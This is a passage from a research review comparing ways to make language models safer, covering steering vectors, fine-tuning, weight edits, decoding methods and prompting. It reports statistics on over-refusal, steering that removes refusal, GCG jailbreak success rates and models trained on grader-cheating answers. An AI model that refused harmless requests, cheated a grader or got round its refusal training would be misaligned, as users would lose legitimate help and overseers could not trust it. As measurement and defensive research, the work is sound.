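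### Toxic language in GPT-2

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared extra training with several ways of controlling text as the model writes it. They used the smallest GPT-2 and about 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from the web. They scored 25 continuations of each prompt for toxicity with Perspective API. As in the toxicity studies described earlier, they took the highest score for each prompt and averaged these over all prompts. They also reported the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

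Two of the methods used training. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trained the model on non-toxic documents, with a version trained on toxic documents as a check. Label training put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" tag before each training document, and the researchers then put the "non-toxic" tag before every prompt. The other three methods acted during generation. Vocabulary shifting raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, a word filter set the probability of listed slurs and swearwords to zero, and PPLM used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations.

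| Method | Highest score: no prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Any toxic text: no prompt | Toxic prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DAPT, non-toxic text | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| DAPT, toxic text | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Label training | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
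| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

PPLM had the lowest toxicity in every column, followed by DAPT on non-toxic text. Gehman and colleagues called PPLM a decoding method, but under the definitions used here it is a weight-level intervention because it changes activations. The two methods that changed only the choice of token did much worse than DAPT.

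PPLM's lead over DAPT may not be real. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the researchers generated only 10 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, which gave it fewer chances to write something toxic. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, PPLM's score of 0.49 would rise to 1 − 0.51^2.5, or 0.81, with 25 continuations. Prompts vary in risk, so the true figure lies between 0.49 and 0.81. For non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives a range of 0.17 to 0.37. DAPT's scores of 0.59 and 0.23 fall inside these ranges, so either method could be better.

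These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 does not refuse requests, and DExperts and its guide models came a year later.

### Mixing data or merging models

A developer who wants a model to be both safe and useful can train one model on a mix of safety and general examples, or train separate models and merge their weights. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that merging balanced safety and usefulness better.

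The two largest gains from merging came from different rules, so no single model had both. TIES reduced harm by 10.4% compared with mixing, and plain averaging improved general performance by 8.6%. TIES keeps only the largest entries of each weight difference and discards those whose sign conflicts with the majority. The best rule for both goals at once was SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It improved general performance by 7% and reduced harm by 3.1%.

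The study also trained a separate model on safety and general data in each language, then merged the models. Compared with a single model trained on all the languages together, merging reduced harmful output by up to 6.6% and improved general performance by up to 3.8%. It could also make it easier to add a language later, because the developer would train one more model and merge again instead of retraining on all the languages.

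Both methods in this comparison start with training on safety data, so the comparison shows how best to combine the results of training but doesn't test whether a weight-level intervention can replace a dataset.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The 500 concepts came from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in Google's Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it.

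GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (c), related to the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer's score is zero if any of its three ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question scores zero.

The table averages the scores for the two layers tested in each model.

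| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting came first overall and fine-tuning second. On the smaller Gemma model, though, prompting only tied with LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning even though it changes activations. Prompting's lead came from the larger model, probably because that model follows instructions better. If so, the gap could be even wider on current models, which are far more capable than either Gemma.

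Uneven tuning doesn't explain the weak steering results. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, and they also chose the best steering strength for each concept. They used half of the test instructions to choose the strength and the other half for scoring. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength setting.

Most of the transfer experiments described earlier used vectors built from some version of the difference between average activations. In AxBench, this method was among the best for detecting a concept but scored only 0.24 out of 2 for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between detection and steering.

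Still, vectors might work well for refusal even if they work poorly for making a model talk about a bridge. Safety training has already taught most chat models to refuse, so a vector only has to trigger an existing behaviour. Abu Shairah and colleagues' refusal vectors, for example, could work well even when built from a single pair of requests.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. When the researchers used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoders' features, the features performed almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. That would put them far above the 0.16 and 0.17 in the table and close to ReFT-r1 or better, but still behind prompting, which scored much higher than LoRA on the larger model. Better feature selection would not make the features easier to move to another model.

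### What steering does to the rest of the answer

AxBench counted only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, successful attacks and over-refusal. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The methods include prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not guided decoding.

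The average loss is the mean across eleven side effects, each converted into a loss as a fraction of its scale. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without a larger average loss. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a written prompt by changing activations at every layer. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with an average loss of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with an average loss of 0.12.

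This average depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about a single side effect might therefore have good reason to choose another method.

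The study also tested whether methods trained on English examples work on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The retention score is the improvement in the overall AxBench score in those four languages divided by the improvement in English. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model.

| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Relevance lost: English | Relevance lost: other languages | Retention |
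|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Full fine-tuning, 13 concepts | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The simple steering vector in the last row expressed its concept equally well in all the languages, but its retention was only 0.46. The vector made answers much less relevant outside English, and the loss of fluency also grew from 0.26 to 0.58. If the same happens when a vector is moved to another model, a test that measures only the intended behaviour could show perfect transfer and miss most of the damage to relevance and fluency.

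Yang and colleagues tried many strengths for the adjustable methods but applied every single-layer steering method at layer 20 in both models. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. The best depth varies between models, so some methods might have done better at another layer. The choice of layer would not explain A-PSR's side effects, because A-PSR acts on every layer.

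Both benchmarks provide limited evidence on full fine-tuning. It requires a lot of computation, so both research teams trained it on only 20 concepts. SteerScope's language test left out concepts about code and mathematics, so it used only 13 of the 20 for the smaller model.

Both benchmarks also rely on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. In a check where five people each rated 30 answers, the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the people themselves. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between methods deserve little confidence.

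Most of the concepts were not about safety, which appears in SteerScope only as a side effect, so the result doesn't establish that prompting is the best way to make a model refuse. Users may also try to override a safety prompt, which is a problem that a prompt about bridges doesn't face.

### Eight methods that need no training

Si and colleagues tested safety directly, using eight methods that require no training on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods applied at the input were Llama 2's default system prompt and three prompting methods that were more elaborate, including goal prioritisation, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness and shows it examples.

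CAA and SEA both work inside the model. CAA adds a steering vector, and SEA projects activations towards good examples and away from bad ones. The researchers used one CAA vector for refusal and another for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and set up SEA separately for truthfulness and bias.

DoLa works at the output, comparing the predictions of the model's final and earlier layers. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt designed to elicit bad behaviour, then lowers the logits of tokens that this prompt makes more likely. The model is in effect its own anti-expert, so the vocabularies always match.

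The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful HarmBench requests that each model refused, according to a list of stock phrases.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| System prompt | 90.0 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Goal prioritisation | 99.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 100 |
| CAA, refusal | 75.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| CAA, sycophancy | 79.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.5 |
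| SEA, bias | 51.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 70.0 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| ROSE | 82.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 |

Si and colleagues mostly reused each method's published settings, so the table gives some idea of how well those settings carry over, although they did not move anything from one model to another. The system prompt increased refusal on every model, even though it was written for Llama 2. ROSE raised refusal by 15 points on Mistral and lowered it by 18 on the largest Llama. SEA's settings failed badly on both Llama 3.1 models.

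The refusal vector had no clear effect on any of the four models, since changes of up to 7.5 points could be due to chance with 200 requests. The choice of layer may partly explain this. Si and colleagues applied the vector at layer 13 in the smaller models but at layer 69 of 80 in the largest, while Herbster and colleagues' vectors for other behaviours worked best at much earlier layers in a similar Llama model. The sycophancy vector seems to have done better, but with it applied, a judge's rating of Mistral's general answers fell from 8.2 to 1.7 out of 10.

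Prompting also did well against attacks. GCG, an automated attack, succeeded against Mistral 78% of the time without a defence, 39% with the refusal vector and 18% with ROSE. The system prompt cut the success rate to 10%, and goal prioritisation cut it to 1%. Si and colleagues generated the attacks in advance and tested whether they worked on each defended model. An attacker who could adapt the attack to the defence would probably succeed more often.

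The prompts had side effects of their own. On Mistral, the system prompt raised over-refusal on XSTest from 9% to 23%, and goal prioritisation raised it to 38%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of the over-refusal may be a scoring error. SAGE, a prompting method that asks the model to judge a request's safety before answering, apparently made Mistral refuse every safe prompt. But the list of phrases used to score refusals includes "harmful", "illegal" and "unethical", words that a model is likely to use when it explains that a request is fine. SAGE also raised the rating of Mistral's general answers from 8.2 to 9.1, which would be odd if the model had started refusing everything.

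Si and colleagues conclude that prompts are best for safety, internal methods for truthfulness and bias, and output methods for modest gains with few side effects. Their results only partly support the claim about internal methods. The bias setting of SEA, an internal method, improved accuracy on a bias test for Mistral and Llama 2 but lowered it for both Llama 3.1 models. ROSE, an output method, was the only method that clearly improved truthfulness on most of the models, though it worsened bias scores on all four.

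In timing tests on Llama 2 7B, replies took 8.6 seconds on average without any method, 10.8 with the refusal vector and 19.3 with ROSE. The vector added time because it made replies longer; the time per token was about 27 milliseconds with or without it. ROSE took 54 milliseconds per token, as expected from running the model twice, and DoLa took 44. The system prompt slightly reduced the total time because it made replies shorter.

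The researchers also combined methods on Llama 2 7B, one from each level. None of the eight combinations improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. Si and colleagues consider the system prompt, SEA's truthfulness setting and DoLa the best combination overall, but it raised over-refusal to 83%, from 40% for the original model. Replacing DoLa with ROSE looks better for safety. With ROSE, over-refusal was 37% and GCG attacks succeeded 24% of the time, down from 40%, but the rating of general answers fell from 7.0 to 5.9.

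The system prompt alone had raised over-refusal to 91%, so combining methods can correct a side effect as well as cause one. All four combinations that used SEA's bias setting lowered scores for general answers to near the bottom of the scale. The model already refused 98.5% of the HarmBench requests without any intervention, so these tests could not show much improvement in safety.

### The same direction as a vector and as an edit

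Most comparisons of steering with weight edits use different information for each, which makes it hard to tell whether the form of the intervention matters. Sun and colleagues started from the same kind of examples for both. Their method, Steer2Edit, takes a steering vector v and changes the output weights W of individual attention heads and MLP neurons:

W′ = W + λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector v and k̂ is Wᵀv, each scaled to length 1. The edit therefore changes that component's output only along the steering direction, and most strongly for inputs where the output already points that way.

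The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for an average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

where ρ limits the overall size of the edit and α controls how many components it skips. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 2.25. One with g = −0.4, which works against refusal, gets −1, and one with g = 0.2 stays unchanged.

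The table compares several methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It shows the average refusal rate under two kinds of attack and the average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Method | Refusal under attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit (weight edit to one layer) | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| ITI (steers selected attention heads) | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| AUSteer (steers selected units) | 77.2% | 30.2% |
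| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

Steer2Edit refused more attacks than ITI at about the same accuracy. AUSteer could nearly match Steer2Edit's refusal rate, at 87.5%, but its accuracy then fell to 16.0%. Ordinary steering caused more over-refusal for the same protection. At a strength that raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from the original model's 60% to 66%, the steered model refused 60.5% of attacks, compared with 88.1% for Steer2Edit.

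The method also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version, raising refusal under attack from 66.6% to 97.0%. But accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, and mathematics scores almost halved. Moderate steering raised refusal to 78.9% and lowered accuracy only to 48.1%, a trade-off some developers would prefer.

Steer2Edit both stores its change in the weights and chooses which components to change, and Sun and colleagues point out that their comparison with vectors doesn't separate the two factors. When they spread the edit over all the components, Llama 2's refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its accuracy to 6%. Choosing the right components therefore seems essential, but it is unknown how much storing the change in the weights contributes to the edits' advantage over vectors.

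Steer2Edit also had the advantage of more tuning. The researchers searched 125 combinations of its three settings and then refined the search for each model, while ordinary steering had only one setting to adjust, its strength. The best range for Steer2Edit's attention setting was 0.16 to 0.24 on Llama 2 7B and 0.42 to 0.50 on Mistral, so each new model needs its own search. Sun and colleagues report that a search takes minutes.

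Full fine-tuning on the refusals used to build the vector raised refusal under attack but often ruined accuracy, and a rank-1 adapter trained on the same refusals had almost no effect. A small set of refusals without any helpful answers is poor training data, so this comparison, like DINM's win over fine-tuning and DPO, probably understates what training can do.

A developer could use Steer2Edit on an unrelated model by translating the steering vectors and calculating a new edit from that model's weights. This should be possible in principle because Steer2Edit accepts vectors from any source, but Sun and colleagues did not test it.

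### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Two further methods try to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait from otherwise useful training data. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that tells the model to show the trait. Preventative steering adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations during training. The developer removes the instruction or vector afterwards.

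Inoculation prompting changes the training data by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". If the instruction already makes a bad reply likely, the loss on that reply is small, so training should change the weights less. Preventative steering can have the same effect by adding a vector to the model's activations during training.

Experiments in 2026 compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, a small Gemma model trained on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model agreed. This training could also teach the model to agree with wrong answers. Preventative steering reduced this effect more than inoculation prompting did, without making the model worse at mathematics. But the result depended on how the researchers built the steering vector, and one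 based on less closely related prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

Two other experiments trained models on obvious lies or on answers that cheat a grading system, either of which can make a model misbehave more generally. Both methods eliminated this wider misbehaviour. But without them, the misbehaviour appeared in only 2.6% and 1.4% of answers, and the test had eight questions, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference between the methods.

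A model trained with inoculation prompting may show the trait again when a user supplies the instruction used in training. Models trained with preventative steering were less prone to this in most of the tests. However, the instruction should be easier to reuse with another model than the steering vector, though the experiments did not test reuse of either.

### Did any comparison test transfer?

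None of these comparisons transferred all three types of intervention to another model. The table shows what each comparison covered, where "data" means any training on examples.

| Comparison | What it compared | Tuning | What moved between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Data, activations, decoding | Smaller test for PPLM | Nothing |
| *Mix Data or Merge Models?* | Mixed data, merged weights | Best merging rule reported for each goal | Weights, by merging |
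| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | Prompting, data, steering | Separate for each method; extra choice of strength for steering | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues, SteerScope | Prompting, data, steering | Many strengths, but one fixed layer for many methods | Nothing |
| Si and colleagues | Prompting, steering, decoding | Mostly published settings | Settings and prompts only |
| Sun and colleagues, Steer2Edit | Steering, weight edits, data | More settings searched for Steer2Edit than for ordinary steering | Nothing |
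| Inoculation prompting and preventative steering | Data, activations | Several prompts tried in some tests | Nothing |

Only the oldest comparison covers all three families (data, weights and decoding), and it used a single small model. None of the comparisons includes a guide model. The closest available evidence is Chawla and colleagues' own test of AlignBeam, in which a fixed refusal opening did about as well as the guide model against direct requests.

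The ranking of interventions within one model could easily change when they are moved to another. Suppose a steering vector cuts harmful answers by 50 points in the model it was built for, and a guide cuts them by 30. If the vector's retention in a new model is 0.4 and the guide's is 0.9, the vector now cuts harmful answers by 20 points and the guide by 27. To test this, researchers would have to make a dataset, a vector or weight difference, and a guide from the same source model, then compare each with a native version in the same target models, at the same rate of over-refusal.

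## What else changes in the model?

A safety intervention may cause over-refusal, but it may also make the model worse at handling a dialect, recalling facts or solving mathematics problems. Some of this damage comes from biased data or a biased classifier, and it appears in every family of interventions that uses them. The rest depends on the method, its settings and the target model, so finding no damage in the source model is weak evidence that the target will be unharmed.

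### Detoxification and minority language

Two studies from 2021 found that reducing toxicity made models worse at language used by or about minority groups. The models they tested are long out of date, but the cause they identified could affect any method in use today.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium. DAPT trained the model further, PPLM changed its activations, and GeDi used a smaller guide model to shift its next-token probabilities. Output filtering generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

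The researchers measured how each method affected perplexity on harmless tweets, leaving out output filtering because it doesn't change the model's predictions. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Others mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities. Stronger settings widened such gaps. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and GeDi at high strength raised that ratio to almost 400.

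Crowdworkers also compared continuations from each method with the original model's. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except DAPT made the text less fluent. With every method, the text strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. DAPT seems to have damaged fluency least, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers did not adjust the methods to remove equal amounts of toxicity. Some of the damage probably also came from training on online comments and testing on tweets.

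In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared PPLM and output filtering with a stricter data-level method. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on only the least toxic 22% of its usual documents. After toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 41% with filtered training data, 31% with output filtering and 76% with PPLM. Combining all three lowered it to 8%.

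The training filter made the model worse at predicting text in general, and it affected some kinds of text more than others. The original model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more on African-American English than on White-Aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

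Output filtering appeared to do little harm by the same measure, raising the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can hide severe bias in a filter. If a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, no text becomes less likely by more than a factor of ε. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

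Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about female actors. With ε at 0.01 and texts of 100 tokens, the loss rises by no more than 0.046, even though the system has almost stopped writing about these women. A developer therefore has to check the filtered system's output as well as its loss.

### How a biased label spreads

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. Also, many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

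Suppose annotators wrongly label 30 of 100 harmless tweets in one dialect as toxic, but only 5 of 100 in another. A training filter based on those labels then removes six times as many harmless examples of the first dialect. A classifier that learns from the labels will push activations away from that dialect, and a guide model will lower the probability of its words. Switching to another family of interventions, or moving the intervention to a new model, does not remove the error. Over-refusal can spread the same way, through refusal data or a guide model.

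A biased classifier can also distort the evaluation. For Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters found that most of the very high-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models were not toxic. Further tuning against that classifier might have removed more harmless text about gay people while appearing to improve safety.

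### When steering changes other behaviours

Steering can have side effects even when its labels are sound, because a direction that changes one behaviour may also affect others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, call this entanglement. Their benchmark, first released in 2025 and since revised, uses 18 datasets to cover nine perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- implicit bias, such as stereotyped answers
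- explicit bias, such as agreeing with hateful statements
- intrinsic hallucination, where an answer conflicts with the supplied text
- extrinsic hallucination, where the model makes unsupported claims
- social behaviour, including flattery and prolonging conversations unnecessarily
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtly altering a user's opinion when rewording it
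- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

The researchers steered the first five and measured the effects on all nine in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used five steering methods. DIM and ACE find the difference between average activations and remove that direction, but ACE then restores a typical baseline amount of it. CAA adds a difference calculated from multiple-choice examples. PCA adds the direction in which the example activations vary most. LAT finds similar directions from differences between random pairs of activations and adds them across several layers.

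If y is the model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, entanglement over the n datasets outside the steered perspective is

E = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one of two scores rises by 0.10 and the other falls by 0.10, their average change is zero but E is 0.10. A large drop in one score can still go unnoticed, because E is also 0.10 if one of 16 scores falls by 0.40 and the other 15 stay the same.

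Removing refusal made social behaviour worse in all three models, especially flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation. Across the whole benchmark, social behaviour scores fell by as much as 76%. Everyday morality scores also fell, by up to 26%. Llama's morality and explicit bias scores got much worse, while Qwen's barely changed.

Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama agree more often with right-leaning ones. A developer who had tested only Gemma would have expected the wrong change in Llama. Across all models and methods, the shifts in political answers ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right.

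The refusal results come from removing refusal, which makes models less safe. Siu and colleagues did not test adding refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. However, most of the models that Abu Shairah and colleagues steered towards refusal still answered nearly all harmless requests. Adding refusal may not have the opposite side effects to removing it, so SteeringSafety provides only indirect evidence about protective refusal vectors.

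### Steering only some requests

Conditional steering applies the intervention only to requests that seem to need it. The software compares the request's activations h with a condition vector c, using cosine similarity:

apply steering if (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) > τ

The threshold τ is set in advance. The pipe-bomb question might score 0.8 and the Python question 0.3. With τ at 0.5, only the pipe-bomb question triggers the steering, so the model answers the Python question as it normally would.

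Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with two ways of steering every request. One excluded any setting that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. The other had no such limit, which made steering more effective for refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. Conditional steering removed refusal about as effectively as the unlimited version, with entanglement close to that of the limited version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three.

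Conditional steering worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold and triggered steering too often. It can also fail when it triggers correctly, because the condition controls only when steering is applied and does not make the steering direction more specific. After conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination, Llama complied with more harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on morality.

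Conditional steering is also harder to transfer between models than ordinary steering. It requires translating the condition vector as well as the steering vector, and recalibrating the threshold on requests to the target model.

### Changes to facts that were already right

The clearest comparison of side effects across families concerns factual consistency, not safety. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, July 2026) examines how a model may answer the same question differently in different languages. Asked about someone with two citizenships, for example, it might name one country in English and the other in Spanish. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

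The study compared steering vectors, two adapters trained with DPO, and a prompt that told the model to take the perspective of a typical person from the relevant country. One adapter learned from the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers as the steering vectors. The other learned from questions about everyday culture, such as when people eat dinner.

To measure side effects, Manev used held-out facts that had not needed correction. Manev sampled ten answers to each question at each of two temperatures, which control how much the answers vary. The target probability mass is the share of these answers that match the model's answer in the target language. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 for one fact is a change of −0.1. The table shows the average absolute change and the average signed change.

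| Intervention | Average size of change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.0203 | −0.0200 |
| Prompting | 0.0041 | +0.0033 |
| DPO, factual pairs | 0.0019 | −0.0003 |
| DPO, cultural questions | 0.0011 | +0.0004 |

Steering changed the held-out answers about ten times as much as the adapter trained on the same pairs did. The training data therefore cannot explain the difference, but the choice of settings might. Manev selected each vector's layer and strength by how well it corrected the inconsistent facts, without limiting side effects. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grow with steering strength, so a weaker vector might have changed the held-out answers less.

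An average change of 0.02 also hides many changes to individual facts. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the model worse on 182 facts and better on 36, and the Spanish vector made it worse on 234 and better on 58. If the first of the two steering averages ignored the sign of each fact's change, that many improvements should make the two averages differ more than they do. Manev probably averaged over facts before removing the sign. If so, gains and losses partly cancelled, and the table understates how much individual answers changed.

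Prompting had a broad effect that did not show up on the held-out facts. On 50 cultural questions per language, it raised the share of answers typical of the target country from 32.7% to 86.0%, while steering and the factual adapter left that share almost unchanged. This would be a side effect for someone who wants to correct only citizenship, though it would suit someone who wants the model to adopt a Spanish perspective.

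### Reasoning after safety training

Preference training barely changed the held-out facts in Manev's study, but safety training can do much more damage to reasoning. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(reasoning score before − reasoning score after, 0)

Their November 2026 study compared safety methods on three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. STAR-1 is a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Alpha-Align is another reinforcement learning method for safety. The table shows average percentage scores on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU.

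| Model size | Before | STAR-1 | GRPO | Alpha-Align | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The existing methods lowered the average score by 1 to 9 points, while SAVeR² left it almost unchanged or slightly higher. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra mistake lowers the average by about 0.7 points. SAVeR² also reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one programming test from 39.8% to 33.7%, a larger loss than the average shows.

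SAVeR² trains on safety and reasoning problems together and compares the weight changes that each would cause. If g_s is the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning, and the two conflict, it replaces g_s with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

If the reasoning update g_r is (1, 0) and the safety update g_s is (−1, 2), the formula changes the safety update to (0, 2). This removes the part that would undo progress on reasoning and keeps the rest. The formula is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on the larger mathematics test with this correction and 90.6% without it.

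SAVeR² was less successful at avoiding over-refusal. Judging by the safety scores, the model in the table is probably the version trained without harmless prompts that look harmful. At 7 billion parameters, that version refused 48% of harmless prompts on average, up from 5% before safety training. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training reduced the rate to 22%. A model can therefore keep its mathematical ability and still become much less useful.

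Part of the safety tax comes from the training text. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, another reasoning model, on three safety datasets. They then repeated the training on versions of the datasets in which the model had rewritten the reasoning and answers in its own words. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning score was 57.8%, and it gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful requests.

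| Dataset | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten text | Safe replies: original text | Safe replies: rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered more than half of the lost reasoning score for two of the datasets, with little or no loss of safety. The training method was the same each time, so much of the original damage came from the mismatch between the text and the model. This strengthens the case for regenerating a dataset's replies with each target model. Some of the loss remained, however, and rewriting helped little with STAR-1.

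The optimiser may matter too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used ESPG to make VibeThinker-3B safer. At each step, ESPG tests 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that score best, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The model solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before training, 185 after ESPG and 176 after GRPO. This result comes from one small model, and the two methods differ in more than the optimiser.

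### Do side effects in the source predict those in the target?

None of these studies moved an intervention to another model and compared its side effects in both. The best available evidence comes from building the same kind of intervention in several models.

Within a family, the patterns can be similar. In Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Siu and colleagues found that removing refusal affected social behaviour most, although the size of the effect varied. Results differ more between families. Gemma and Llama, for example, shifted in opposite political directions. The safety tax varies too. After training on STAR-1, Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost 4 points on reasoning tests and Xie and colleagues' model lost 17, although the tests and training settings also differed.

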